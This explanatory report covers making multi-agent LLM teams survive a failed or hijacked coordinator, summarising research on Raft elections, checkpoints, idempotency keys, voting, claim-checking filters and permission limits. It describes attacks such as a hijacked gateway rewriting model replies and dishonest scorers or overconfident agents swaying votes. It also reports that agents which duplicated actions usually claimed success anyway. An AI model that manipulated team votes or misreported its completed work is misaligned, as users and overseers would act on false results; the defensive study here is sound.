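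The attack also shows how unnecessary permissions can spread damage. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace it to a compromised security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM ran the scanner in the same environment as its other build steps, where it could read the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions, which it didn't need to scan code. LiteLLM has since begun separating these steps and replacing long-lived credentials with temporary ones.

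Attackers separately targeted LiteLLM's gateway, a server that passes agents' requests to models and stores the keys to their accounts. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported that attackers began exploiting a flaw in late April, days after it became public. The flaw could let them read and perhaps change the gateway's database. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reported that in June, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed attacks using another flaw. The Hacker News (2026) noted that nobody had publicly identified the attackers or their targets, or established whether they had broken into any gateway.

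A gateway is a hub even though it isn't an agent, because it handles every request and reply between a team and its models. Penligent, a security company, describes a demonstration in which researchers at Obsidian Security took control of a gateway using a different set of LiteLLM flaws. They showed that an attacker might then rewrite a model's replies and steer the agents that received them. If the research assistant used such a gateway, the attacker could change the coordinator's plan after the model wrote it, without breaking into the coordinator or its workers.

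## Backup coordinators and recovery

Suppose the research assistant has two backup coordinators, and the original crashes ten minutes into the job. Before the user can get an answer, the team has to complete five steps:

1. Detect the silence. A running coordinator sends a short message called a heartbeat every few seconds, and a backup acts when several in a row fail to arrive.
2. Choose one successor. If both backups took over, the workers would get two sets of instructions.
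3. Restore the state of the job from saved records.
4. Keep the old coordinator from acting. It may only have been slow, and could start sending instructions again.
5. Resume without repeating actions, such as buying the €400 market report a second time.

### Silence and health checks

If the time limit on heartbeats is too short, the team replaces a coordinator that is only busy, but a longer limit leaves the workers idle for longer when the coordinator has actually failed. One call to a language model can take a minute or more, so ordinary software should send the heartbeats while the model works.

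Heartbeats show only that the coordinator's software is running. A coordinator that has mistakenly told all five workers to study the United States still sends heartbeats on time and passes every health check, so no backup takes over.

A crashed run can also appear to have finished with an answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned a public collection of failed runs that included 58 by a version of Magentic-One. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the coordinator and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so a backup triggered only by a missing answer would not have taken over. The collection labels 21 of those 25 failures as the fault of an agent other than the coordinator.

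### Electing a successor by majority

Raft, a protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, combines crash detection, election and record-keeping. It runs on several copies of a program, called replicas. One replica leads, and the others copy its log, a numbered list of its decisions. Suppose there are five replicas and the leader of term 7 crashes:

- Each of the others waits a random length of time for a heartbeat. The one whose timer runs out first starts term 8, votes for itself and asks the rest for their votes.
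- A replica votes at most once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own.
- A candidate with three votes becomes the leader and starts sending heartbeats.
- If no candidate gets three votes, the replicas try again in term 9 after new random waits.

Two candidates can't both get three of the five votes, so no term has more than one leader. The leader treats a decision as final only when three replicas have stored it in their logs. Any three voters include at least one of those replicas, which won't vote for a candidate that lacks the decision, so a new leader always has every final decision.

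Five replicas survive two crashes because the other three are still a majority. After a third crash, the remaining two have to stop because they can't tell whether the three silent replicas have crashed or are still running on the other side of a broken connection, perhaps with their own leader. In general, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) notes, surviving f crashes takes 2f + 1 replicas.

The table shows how often a majority is running if each replica is down 1% of the time and failures are independent.

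| Replicas | Majority | Crashes survived | Majority available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 98.01% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 99.970% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 99.941% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 99.999% |

Two replicas are less reliable than one, because both have to be running. Adding a fourth replica to a group of three likewise adds another part that can fail, and the group can still survive only one crash.

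The five replicas can be small programs that store the log and count votes, with only the current leader calling a language model. The extra replicas therefore add little to the cost of the job.

Term numbers help keep out an old coordinator. If the coordinator of term 7 freezes and resumes during term 8, workers that have received a message from its successor can reject instructions marked with the lower number. But other workers would still follow those instructions, and an outside email service doesn't check term numbers. It is safer to let a coordinator act only after a majority of replicas have stored a record of the action. Replicas that have moved on to term 8 reject the old coordinator's records, so it can't get a majority for any new action. It could still carry out an action it recorded before freezing, which is one reason to make actions safe to repeat.

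### What no election can guarantee

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved a limit that applies to every such election. If messages can take any length of time and even one process may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will reach a common decision.

The proof considers a group of processes that must agree on 0 or 1. At least one starting state must leave both outcomes possible. From any such state, delaying one message for long enough can lead to another state where both outcomes are still possible. The group can therefore run forever without deciding, even though every message eventually arrives. The underlying difficulty is that the other processes cannot tell a crashed process from a very slow one.

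The theorem still allows most elections to succeed. Wang and colleagues note that practical protocols assume partial synchrony, meaning roughly that messages may be late for a while but eventually arrive within some time limit. Raft never has two leaders in one term, however late the messages are. Its random waits make repeated ties unlikely, but it may have no leader while the network is slow, so a team can't rely on it to produce a successor by a fixed deadline.

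Language models are a poor choice for running the election themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 agents different numbers and asked them to settle on one within 50 rounds. No agent had a preference about which number won. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most failures were timeouts. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Telling the larger model's agents that some participants might be malicious, when none were, cut their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

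Both were small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. But a simple program could have solved the fault-free version in one round by having every agent announce its number and adopt the smallest.

### Restoring the job

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state, including the finished reports, the coordinator's plan and its record of decisions.

In Raft, replicas that apply the same log to the same deterministic program reach the same state, but a language model can respond to the same text in different ways. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens even at settings meant to remove randomness, because of rounding differences in the hardware. Suppose the old coordinator had noted that the retail prices "look good apart from the tax issue". Its replacement might take this as approval and use prices that the old coordinator meant to send back.

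Builders can reduce this risk by saving decisions in fixed fields, such as "retail prices: rejected, sales tax missing". Some of the state will still be prose, because a report's doubts and qualifications rarely fit into fields.

A checkpoint of the coordinator alone may also no longer match the team's files. For example, the backup may restore notes from minute six when the shared folder already contains a report from minute nine. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its working environment together. It also gives the restored agent a memory of earlier attempts, including what failed.

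Restoring an accurate record doesn't help if the record contains the mistake that caused the failure. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The typical fault entered about 18% of the way through a run, so most later checkpoints would have included it.

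Noticing a problem was rarely enough either. In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. For example, Magentic-One's coordinator often detected that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. These figures are estimates, because a Claude model classified the failures and the researchers didn't test a restore by rerunning the jobs.

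### Actions that are safe to repeat

If a coordinator orders a market report and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the order or the confirmation was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine models handle this in 25,930 runs with simulated billing, email and other services. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because a check found no sign of it yet.

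Li proved that checking alone can't ensure that a coordinator replaces lost orders without duplicating late ones. Suppose an order for a report is lost in one case and arrives an hour late in another. During that hour, every check gives the same result in both cases. A coordinator that reorders within the hour to replace the lost order will therefore also reorder when the order is only late, and buy the report twice.

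Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is known. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait did so in only 84%.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to an action. A service that supports keys carries out each labelled action once and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li made every service accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent their first attempt without a key.

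A replacement coordinator can reuse a key only if the key survives the crash, so the original coordinator should save the planned purchase and its key before placing the order. If the replacement finds a purchase with no recorded result, it can send the same order with the same key.

Zheng and colleagues show that an agent can repeat a payment when the label isn't saved. They restored an agent to a point just before it paid someone through a simulated bank. The bank recognised repeated payments by their reference numbers, but the restored agent made up a new number and paid twice in all ten runs. In ten runs without a restore, it never paid twice. This was a small test of one model, but the researchers also found user reports or warnings of similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

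Idempotency keys don't help if a service ignores them. *UndoBench* (2026) found that blind retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 512 of 960 trials. It also traced 436 duplicates to six services that could not recognise a repeated request.

For such services, it may be best to ask a person. When Li's simulated services offered neither a key nor any way to check, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When they could check, they duplicated it in 28% to 31% of runs, because they relied on checks that couldn't detect a delayed request. Users can't rely on the agent to report the problem afterwards, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

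### Broker teams and self-healing orchestrators

Kumar, Cohen and Levesque (2000) proposed teams of brokers for early software agents. The brokers jointly commit to serving every agent registered with the team. Kumar and Cohen extended the theory so that brokers commit to the team instead of to its current members, which lets brokers join and leave. *Towards a fault-tolerant multi-agent system architecture* (2000) adds that such a team can keep a set number of brokers running, and supports the approach with experiments.

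A broker is probably easier to replace than the research assistant's coordinator, because it mainly needs a list of registered agents and open requests, not a plan and a history of judgements. The approach therefore suits the market-data agent, the hub of an open network. Its owner could run several copies behind one address, and customers wouldn't need to know which copy had answered. Customers can't run copies themselves because they don't control the agent's data, so their only backup is another supplier.

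Some recent "self-healing" systems don't replace the coordinator. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a coordinator that diagnoses a fault before choosing a response. It might retry after a timeout but look for newer evidence when a source is out of date. Suresh Babu and Agrawal compared this approach with four others in 9,000 simulated runs of 100 tasks, with faults in the tools. The self-healing coordinator completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for making a new plan each time.

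Diagnosis helped most when the coordinator had only one attempt at recovery. The coordinator then completed 94.0% of tasks with diagnosis, compared with 85.3% with retries and 88.2% with replanning. With five attempts, it completed at least 99% with each method. In a smaller test where a live model chose the tools and wrote the answers, it completed every task with each method.

The same researchers also made tools return wrong but plausible results. Without a verifier, the self-healing coordinator passed on a wrong result in 17.6% of runs. With a verifier, it never did. The researchers tested the verifier only on types of error they had prepared, so real mistakes could be harder to catch. The coordinator itself never crashed in these tests, so they show how well it can repair faults around it, but not whether a team can survive its loss.

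### Failures that strike both coordinators

If two coordinators fail independently and each is down 1% of the time, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If either can do the whole job alone, yearly downtime falls from about 88 hours with one coordinator to about 53 minutes with two.

Now suppose that a tenth of each coordinator's downtime comes from causes that stop both at once. They are then down together 0.1% of the time for shared reasons, and each is down another 0.9% of the time for its own reasons. The pair's downtime is approximately

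0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108

which gives an availability of about 99.89%. The yearly downtime is about 9.5 hours, nearly eleven times as long as with independent failures. A third coordinator would raise availability only to about 99.90%, because it would be exposed to the same shared causes.

The takeover can also fail. If the coordinators fail independently but one takeover in ten fails, the pair is down 0.01 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) of the time, which also gives an availability of about 99.89%. Testing takeovers can therefore improve availability as much as finding an independent backup.

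The most obvious way for a coordinator and its backup to fail together is an outage at a model provider they share. An input that both receive can also stop both. For example, the content filter that stopped Magentic-One's coordinator might well have rejected the same request from a replacement.

Using a different provider for the backup makes it less likely that the hub and the backup will fail together, but a different model may also be more likely to interpret the saved history differently from the original hub, which would make the takeover less predictable.

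Running the backup coordinator on a different model also gives limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. After accounting for accuracy, having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, so most of the overlap remained between models from different companies.

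Newer evidence supports this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models in the vote may explain some of that shortfall.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events can cause part of such a correlation, since two sensible forecasters who give an event a 90% chance will both have large errors if it doesn't happen.

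None of these studies measured how often two coordinators would fail on the same job, so their percentages can't replace the one-tenth assumed in the calculation. The studies do suggest that a backup is more likely to repeat the original's mistakes than it would be if the two failed independently.

### Voting on answers

Raft protects a team when its leader stops responding, but it doesn't check whether the leader's records are true. If the leader records a false price, the other replicas copy it. To protect against wrong or deliberately false answers, several coordinators have to work on the same question and compare results. The table shows how many coordinators the team needs if up to f of them fail.

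| Failure | Number needed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Falls silent | 2f + 1 | A majority can exchange messages in time |
| Gives a wrong answer | 2f + 1 | The others agree on the right answer, and the count is honest |
| Lies, without signatures | 3f + 1 | Every coordinator can reach every other directly |
| Lies, with signatures | 2f + 1 | Messages between honest coordinators arrive within a known time |

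*The Six Sigma Agent* treats wrong answers as crash faults, which gives the right number for a simple vote but understates the difficulty, because a mistaken replica votes for its wrong answer while a crashed one doesn't vote. Errors shared by several coordinators weaken the vote further, as in Krishnamaneni's calculation for nine workers.

Counting votes works for questions with fixed answers, such as whether a report includes sales tax, but two good research plans rarely match word for word, so a team has to score them instead. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system without a leader in which several workers answer the same question and a separate group of agents scores every answer. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which limits the influence of a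 few extreme scores.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, this leaderless method got 71 right, compared with 64 and 50 for two schemes in which agents vote on a leader's answer. But Jo and Park simulated the rival schemes and assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still win, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The leaderless method took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty, while the simulated delay of the other schemes grew with each faulty leader they had to replace.

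Jo and Park also added dishonest scorers to a group of eight honest ones. The dishonest scorers gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to the rest. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest scorers, but chose the planted one with seven, even though the honest scorers had a majority. The planted answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, so a subtler false answer might have been chosen with fewer dishonest scorers.

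Agents can easily manipulate a vote if they can choose how much their own votes count. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested seven agents that exchanged answers, including one attacker that always claimed complete confidence. With a method that trusted reported confidence, the agents' average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. When each agent scored the answers it received and ignored the worst, the average stayed at 69.5%. These averages include the attacker's wrong answers, so even a perfect defence could reach only about 86%.

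This protection takes many more model calls. Each agent makes one call to answer, then two in every round, one to score and one to revise, so seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds. A team could save money by voting only on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a large purchase.

The program that counts the votes can become a new hub. If it crashes or an attacker changes the total, the honest votes are useless. Jo and Park's system avoids this by having every scorer calculate the result and send it to the user, who can accept the answer most of them report.

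## Extra routes and checks on the hub's messages

A builder can also keep the hub and make its failure less damaging. Extra links let workers bypass the hub, while filters, scores and permission limits reduce the harm a faulty or hijacked hub can do. But each added part can fail too, and a check that handles every message may become as critical as the hub.

### Links between workers

The research assistant's five workers need at least four links among themselves to stay connected without the coordinator. A sensible choice is a chain that joins related topics: lithium to imports, imports to retail prices, retail prices to subsidies, and subsidies to installation costs. The worker on imports could then tell the worker on retail prices about a new tariff directly. The chain splits if the team also loses one of the three middle workers. Adding a fifth link, from installation costs back to lithium,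 makes a ring, so the remaining workers stay connected even if the team loses the coordinator and any one worker.

Normally the coordinator sends five tasks and receives five reports, a total of ten messages. The table shows how many extra messages the team sends if each worker also sends its report once to every worker it is linked to.

| Links between workers | Total links | Extra messages | Coordinator's betweenness | If the coordinator fails |
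|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 10 | Five isolated workers |
| Chain | 9 | 8 | 4.5 | Workers stay connected |
| Ring | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | Connected, even after one more loss |
| Mesh | 15 | 20 | 0 | Connected, whatever else fails |

A ring therefore doubles the number of messages and a mesh triples it. Real teams may exchange reports many times, which helps explain the 515% overhead Kim and colleagues measured for teams with both a coordinator and some direct links.

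The second route that Zhou and colleagues tested prevented most failures because it carried a copy of the evidence. However, links between workers can't replace a lost coordinator if no worker has the coordinator's plan.

The coordinator could send each worker the user's question and the whole plan along with the worker's first task. This would make five messages longer but add no new ones. If the coordinator then stopped responding, any worker could see which reports were missing, collect them and write the answer. The team would still have to choose one worker to do this, as with standby coordinators. But an attacker who controlled one worker would also see the whole plan.

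Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a feature called agent teams, in which one session leads and assigns tasks. Its teammates can also message one another directly, and the user can talk to any of them without going through the lead. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it has known limitations in resuming sessions and coordinating tasks, both of which a team would need to do if its lead failed.

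### Regional coordinators

A larger team can divide its workers among several coordinators. If five coordinators each manage ten of a team's 50 workers, losing one coordinator cuts off ten workers instead of all 50.

Five regional coordinators have more chances to fail than one. If each is down 1% of the time, the average share of workers without a coordinator is 1% in both designs. With one coordinator, all the workers are cut off 1% of the time. With five independent coordinators, at least one region is cut off 4.9% of the time, but all five are almost never cut off at once. Regional coordinators therefore suit jobs in which partial results are useful, such as a survey of prices in many countries. If the job needs results from every region, regional coordinators make the team less reliable. Adding a single coordinator above the regions would bring back the single point of failure.

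Overlapping regions avoid some of these losses. In the eight-agent hierarchy described earlier, linking every worker to both leaders raises the number of links from 7 to 12, and if any one agent fails, the others stay connected. The workers also need a rule for handling conflicting instructions, such as following their usual leader unless it stops sending messages.

### More links also carry more errors

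The main drawback of extra links is that they also help false beliefs spread, as the spread model used by Xie and colleagues shows. In the earlier example, where each message has a 10% chance of persuading its reader, agents must correct 22% of false beliefs per round without extra links, 32% with the chain added, and 34% with the ring added.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when a team can have enough links to be accurate without having so many that errors multiply. In their model, every agent answers the same question, compares its answer with those of k neighbours and follows the majority. A false claim multiplies at first if

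qτk > 1

where q is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and τ is the average number of times a misled agent passes the claim along each link before someone corrects it.

Suppose there are 32 agents, each right 65% of the time on its own. For a majority vote to be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If τ is 0.12 and q is one third, errors die out as long as agents have fewer than 25 neighbours, so 16 to 24 neighbours would meet both conditions. If q is two thirds, the limit drops to 12.5 neighbours and no network meets both. The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes, so real teams might need more neighbours or never reach 90%.

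This conflict arises because each new link adds messages. If agents instead divide a fixed number of messages among their neighbours, the number of links no longer affects whether an error starts to multiply. The research assistant's workers could also leave their direct links unused until the coordinator stopped sending messages. Until then, the links would use almost no resources and spread no errors, but they also couldn't carry the news about the tariff.

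Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented questions, planting one false answer each time. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted it in a ring, 1.33 when each agent had four neighbours, and 1.67 in a mesh. The prompts stated how reliable each source was, and the model always followed the more reliable one. In every network this led a third of neighbours to accept the false answer, so the increase came entirely from having more neighbours. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how easily agents mislead one another in normal work.

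### Rewiring a large network

In a large network, the arrangement of links can matter as much as their number. In *Mitigation of Malicious Attacks on Networks*, Schneider, Moreira and colleagues (2011) looked for arrangements that would survive the loss of hubs better while using no extra links.

They measured robustness by removing the best-connected node, recalculating all the degrees, and repeating until no nodes were left. If s(Q) is the share of the original N nodes in the largest connected group after Q removals, then

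R = (1/N) × [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)]

A break-up threshold measures only when a network collapses, whereas R also includes the damage before that. R is about 1/N for a large star and about 0.5 for a large mesh. For the six-agent research assistant, R is 0.14 as a star, 0.31 with the chain, 0.36 with the ring and 0.42 as a mesh. The ring therefore provides 80% of the mesh's improvement over the star with half as many links between workers.

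To improve a network, Schneider and colleagues picked two links at random and swapped their ends. For example, links between A and B and between C and D became links between A and C and between B and D. They kept the swap only if it increased R, then tried another pair. When designing new networks, they stopped after 10,000 attempts in a row without improvement.

A swap never changes any node's degree. Without this restriction, the best network has no hubs. When the researchers fixed only the total number of links, three very different kinds of network all ended up with nodes of nearly equal degree. Keeping degrees fixed shows how much a network can gain while its hubs stay as large as before. It is also more realistic, since an agent that can serve ten partners may not cope with 50, and customers may have good reasons to prefer a popular supplier.

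The same restriction prevents the method from improving a star. Every link in the research assistant has the coordinator at one end, so no swap can create a link between two workers. A small team has to add links instead, as in the chain and the ring.

Schneider and colleagues tested the method on the European power grid, with 1,254 generators and 1,811 lines, and on a map of Internet service providers with 1,098 nodes and 6,089 links. They rejected any swap that increased the total length of the lines or cables. Changing about 5% of the links raised R by 45% for the power grid and 55% for the Internet map. Changing just two lines in the power grid raised its R by 15%.

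The rewired networks collapsed after about the same number of removals as the original ones, but larger parts of them stayed connected until then. In an agent network, many more agents could therefore keep working while the owners repair the first few hubs.

When the researchers applied the method to scale-free networks without limits on length or the number of swaps, the resulting networks resembled onions. The largest hubs formed a tightly linked core, surrounded by rings of nodes with fewer and fewer links. Almost any two nodes of equal degree could reach each other without going through a node of higher degree, so the outer rings stayed connected when an attacker removed the core. The average path became slightly longer. *Onion structure and network robustness*, published later the same year, describes a faster way to build such networks while keeping every node's degree fixed.

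An onion structure doesn't protect against every kind of failure. In *Enhancing network robustness for malicious attacks*, Zeng and Liu (2012) found that making a network more robust to the loss of nodes doesn't necessarily make it more robust to the loss of links. The arrangement that best survived the loss of links looked entirely different from an onion.

The linked core may also help false messages spread. *Robustness and Assortativity for Diffusion-like Processes in Scale-free Networks* (2011) compared 2,100 networks of 10,000 nodes and found that the epidemic threshold was about 60% higher where hubs were least linked to one another than where they were most linked. *Impact of network assortativity on epidemic and vaccination behaviour* (2020) likewise found that ρ, the measure of feedback in the spread model, rises as nodes link more to others of similar degree. Onions have more structure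 than this kind of linking alone, and Schneider and colleagues found one network of this type much more fragile than an onion with the same degrees. But an onion's hubs are also closely linked, so a design that copes well when hubs go silent may cope badly when they send false prices.

Rewiring also needs someone with authority over the links. A power company can move its own lines, but nobody can order thousands of independent customers to change suppliers. Links between agents can't be swapped freely either, because a customer that needs battery prices can't use a supplier of weather forecasts. A directory that recommends suppliers could encourage customers to keep a second supplier, but this adds links instead of swapping them.

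### Topologies that tolerate random errors

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, studied teams of 10 to 20 language-model agents that answer the same question, read some of the other agents' answers, revise their own and finally vote. To simulate failures, they made each agent give a random answer with probability p in each round. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, then

resilience = (1/F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

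A team that lost no accuracy would score 1, and one whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5. The researchers estimated the integral from error rates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The score measures only how much of its original accuracy a team keeps, so an inaccurate team can score well. One ten-agent team had an accuracy of only 40.6% on chess questions but a resilience score of 0.812.

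Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. In a case study where teams had the same number of agents and links and the same instructions, a hierarchy was more resilient than a centralised team. This is probably because a random answer from the central agent reaches most of the team at once, while one from a middle agent in a hierarchy reaches fewer agents directly. Better instructions also raised resilience substantially.

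The researchers then trained a language model to design topologies. Testing one ten-agent team on maths problems could take hours, so they first trained a smaller model to predict whether a team would answer a question correctly. Its predictions were 86% accurate. They rewarded the language model for topologies that the smaller model rated as resilient. A second stage rewrote each agent's instructions, using examples in which neighbours had corrected or misled that agent.

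The complete method had the highest resilience in all 27 combinations of task, team size and number of links. Its lead over the best of four rival methods ranged from 0.002 to 0.091 and averaged about 0.03. The topologies and the instructions both contributed to these gains, since resilience fell on all three sets of tasks when the researchers left out either stage.

For ten agents and ten links, the designer gave every agent the same number of links. This agrees with Schneider and colleagues' finding that an equal distribution is best when only the total number of links is fixed. But these teams could do without a hub because all their agents worked on the same question and no agent held a plan. The research assistant still needs an agent to divide up the work and combine the reports.

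ResMAS also tested only random failures. At an error rate of 0.2, every agent, including a central one, gives a random answer in one round out of five. The experiment did not make the hub fail on purpose or compare that with the failure of another agent, so it doesn't show how much the generated topologies would help against an attacker who targets the best-connected agent.

### Checking messages claim by claim

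Extra routes don't help if the coordinator sends the same false date to everyone. To stop such errors, Xie and colleagues built a filter that intercepts each message before it reaches other agents. The filter splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed:

- If a confirmed claim supports the new one, the filter lets it through.
- If a confirmed claim contradicts it, the filter returns the message to its sender with the evidence and asks for a correction.
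- If the record doesn't settle the matter, the claim is uncertain, and what happens next depends on the filter's mode.

Speed mode passes on uncertain claims with a warning. Balanced mode looks for outside evidence when an uncertain claim comes from a hub, such as an agent that makes decisions or summarises other agents' work. Strict mode looks for evidence on every uncertain claim.

Suppose the research assistant's coordinator writes that the tax cut on home batteries began in 2021. If the record gives 2023, the filter sends the message back. If the record has no date, Balanced mode looks up the date because the claim came from the coordinator. The same claim from the worker on subsidies would only get a warning.

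The researchers planted one false claim in each run and tested the filter in a chain, a mesh and a star. The table shows how often the claim failed to reach the final result, averaged over the three layouts. The first row covers runs with no filter, in which agents reviewed their own messages.

| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Time per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 101 seconds | 13,212 |
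| Speed | 89% | 150 seconds | 20,789 |
| Balanced | 93% | 179 seconds | 30,947 |
| Strict | 94% | 215 seconds | 56,314 |

All three modes compare claims with the record and block contradictions, and this produced most of the improvement. Checking hubs first was also efficient, since Balanced mode did almost as well as Strict while using 45% fewer tokens.

The filter did worst in the star, the topology closest to the research assistant's. There, it kept the false claim out of an average of 76% of final results in Speed mode, 86% in Balanced and 85% in Strict. In one combination of task and attack, the figure for Speed was only 20%. The claim that the filter prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs therefore holds for each mode's average, but not for every topology.

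The defence had to block false claims to work. In a separate test, a version that detected false claims but didn't block them protected only 3.1% of runs, about the same as no defence. A version that judged whole messages instead of single claims protected 40%.

A filter can also do harm by blocking true claims. Xie and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they do report how often a run both avoided the false claim and produced a usable result. In each mode, this figure was only 1 to 2 percentage points below the share of runs that avoided the false claim, so false blocks seldom ruined a whole task. By contrast, AGrail, a filter that replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder, kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a result that was both safe and usable.

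The filter's first check is cautious, which probably causes some unnecessary work. A small language model compares each claim with the record. In a test on real and invented claims, it wrongly accepted only 2.3% of unsupported ones. The published percentages imply that the test used about 52 claims and that the model recognised only 4 of the 8 supported ones. Depending on the mode, the filter would send the supported claims that the model missed on with a warning, spend time checking them, or return them if it mistook them for contradictions.

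The filter can become a new single point of failure because, like the Inspector described earlier, it handles every message. If it crashes, the builder has to choose between stopping all messages and letting them through unchecked. A mistake in its record could be worse. If the filter wrongly confirmed 2021 as the date of the tax cut, it would block the worker who found the right date. Running several copies would protect against a crash, but they would all need the same record and could share any error in it. A safer design would let any agent challenge a confirmed claim with new evidence.

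### Scoring agents on their record

Credibility scoring gives more weight to agents that have been reliable in the past. In the system described by Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a score such as 0.5. After each question, a judge, usually another language model, rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed. The system then updates each score:

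new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

Here η controls how quickly scores change. If η is 0.2, the score of an agent that contributes half of a completely wrong answer drops from 0.5 to 0.45. After ten such answers, its score is about 0.17. The method therefore suits teams that work together repeatedly and gives little protection on a first job.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested teams of five small models, three of which tried to mislead the others. Showing the coordinator a judge's scores for each agent's contributions usually raised accuracy by 5 to 26 percentage points. In one case accuracy rose by 51 points, and in another it fell by 7. A simple majority vote did better than scoring on one set of maths problems, where the judge often misjudged the contributions.

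The scores don't protect the team from its own coordinator. When the coordinator is a language model that combines the answers, the system relies on it being trustworthy, and a dishonest one could ignore the scores. An attacker who took over a reliable coordinator would also inherit its good reputation.

The judge is another single point of failure. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with a much weaker judge, the best team's accuracy on maths problems fell by 54%. Even GPT-4o mini often misjudged code. The researchers suggest using a more capable judge, but point out that such a model might do better by answering the question itself.

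The method described earlier from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* needs no central judge because each agent ignores up to F of the answers it rates lowest. The network needs enough links for good answers to keep circulating after agents ignore some of their neighbours. Under the paper's condition, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its group.

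The research assistant's star network fails this test even for F = 1, because two workers can each form a group of one, and each has only the coordinator as a neighbour. A worker that ignored the coordinator would hear from nobody. Adding the chain of four links between workers is enough for the network to pass. But the workers could use this method only for questions they can all answer, such as the date of the tax cut. The worker on lithium, for example, has no good way to score a report on installation costs.

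In an open network, each customer could score a hub itself instead of relying on a shared judge. For example, customers of the market-data agent could compare the agent's prices with later invoices and switch suppliers if the errors grew. One customer's bad judgement would then affect only its own choices. However, customers would discover a false price only after using it, and many may have no invoices to compare.

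### Limits on the coordinator's permissions

Xie and colleagues mention least-privilege access, which means giving each agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, a low spending limit on the coordinator restricts how much money it can waste if it makes a mistake or an attacker controls it.

Suppose the research assistant's coordinator can buy market reports. With only a limit of €50 per purchase, an attacker could still spend €5,000 by making a hundred purchases. Adding a total limit of €500 caps the loss, and the user could approve single purchases over €50, such as a €400 report. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because a confident message might persuade a language model to make an exception.

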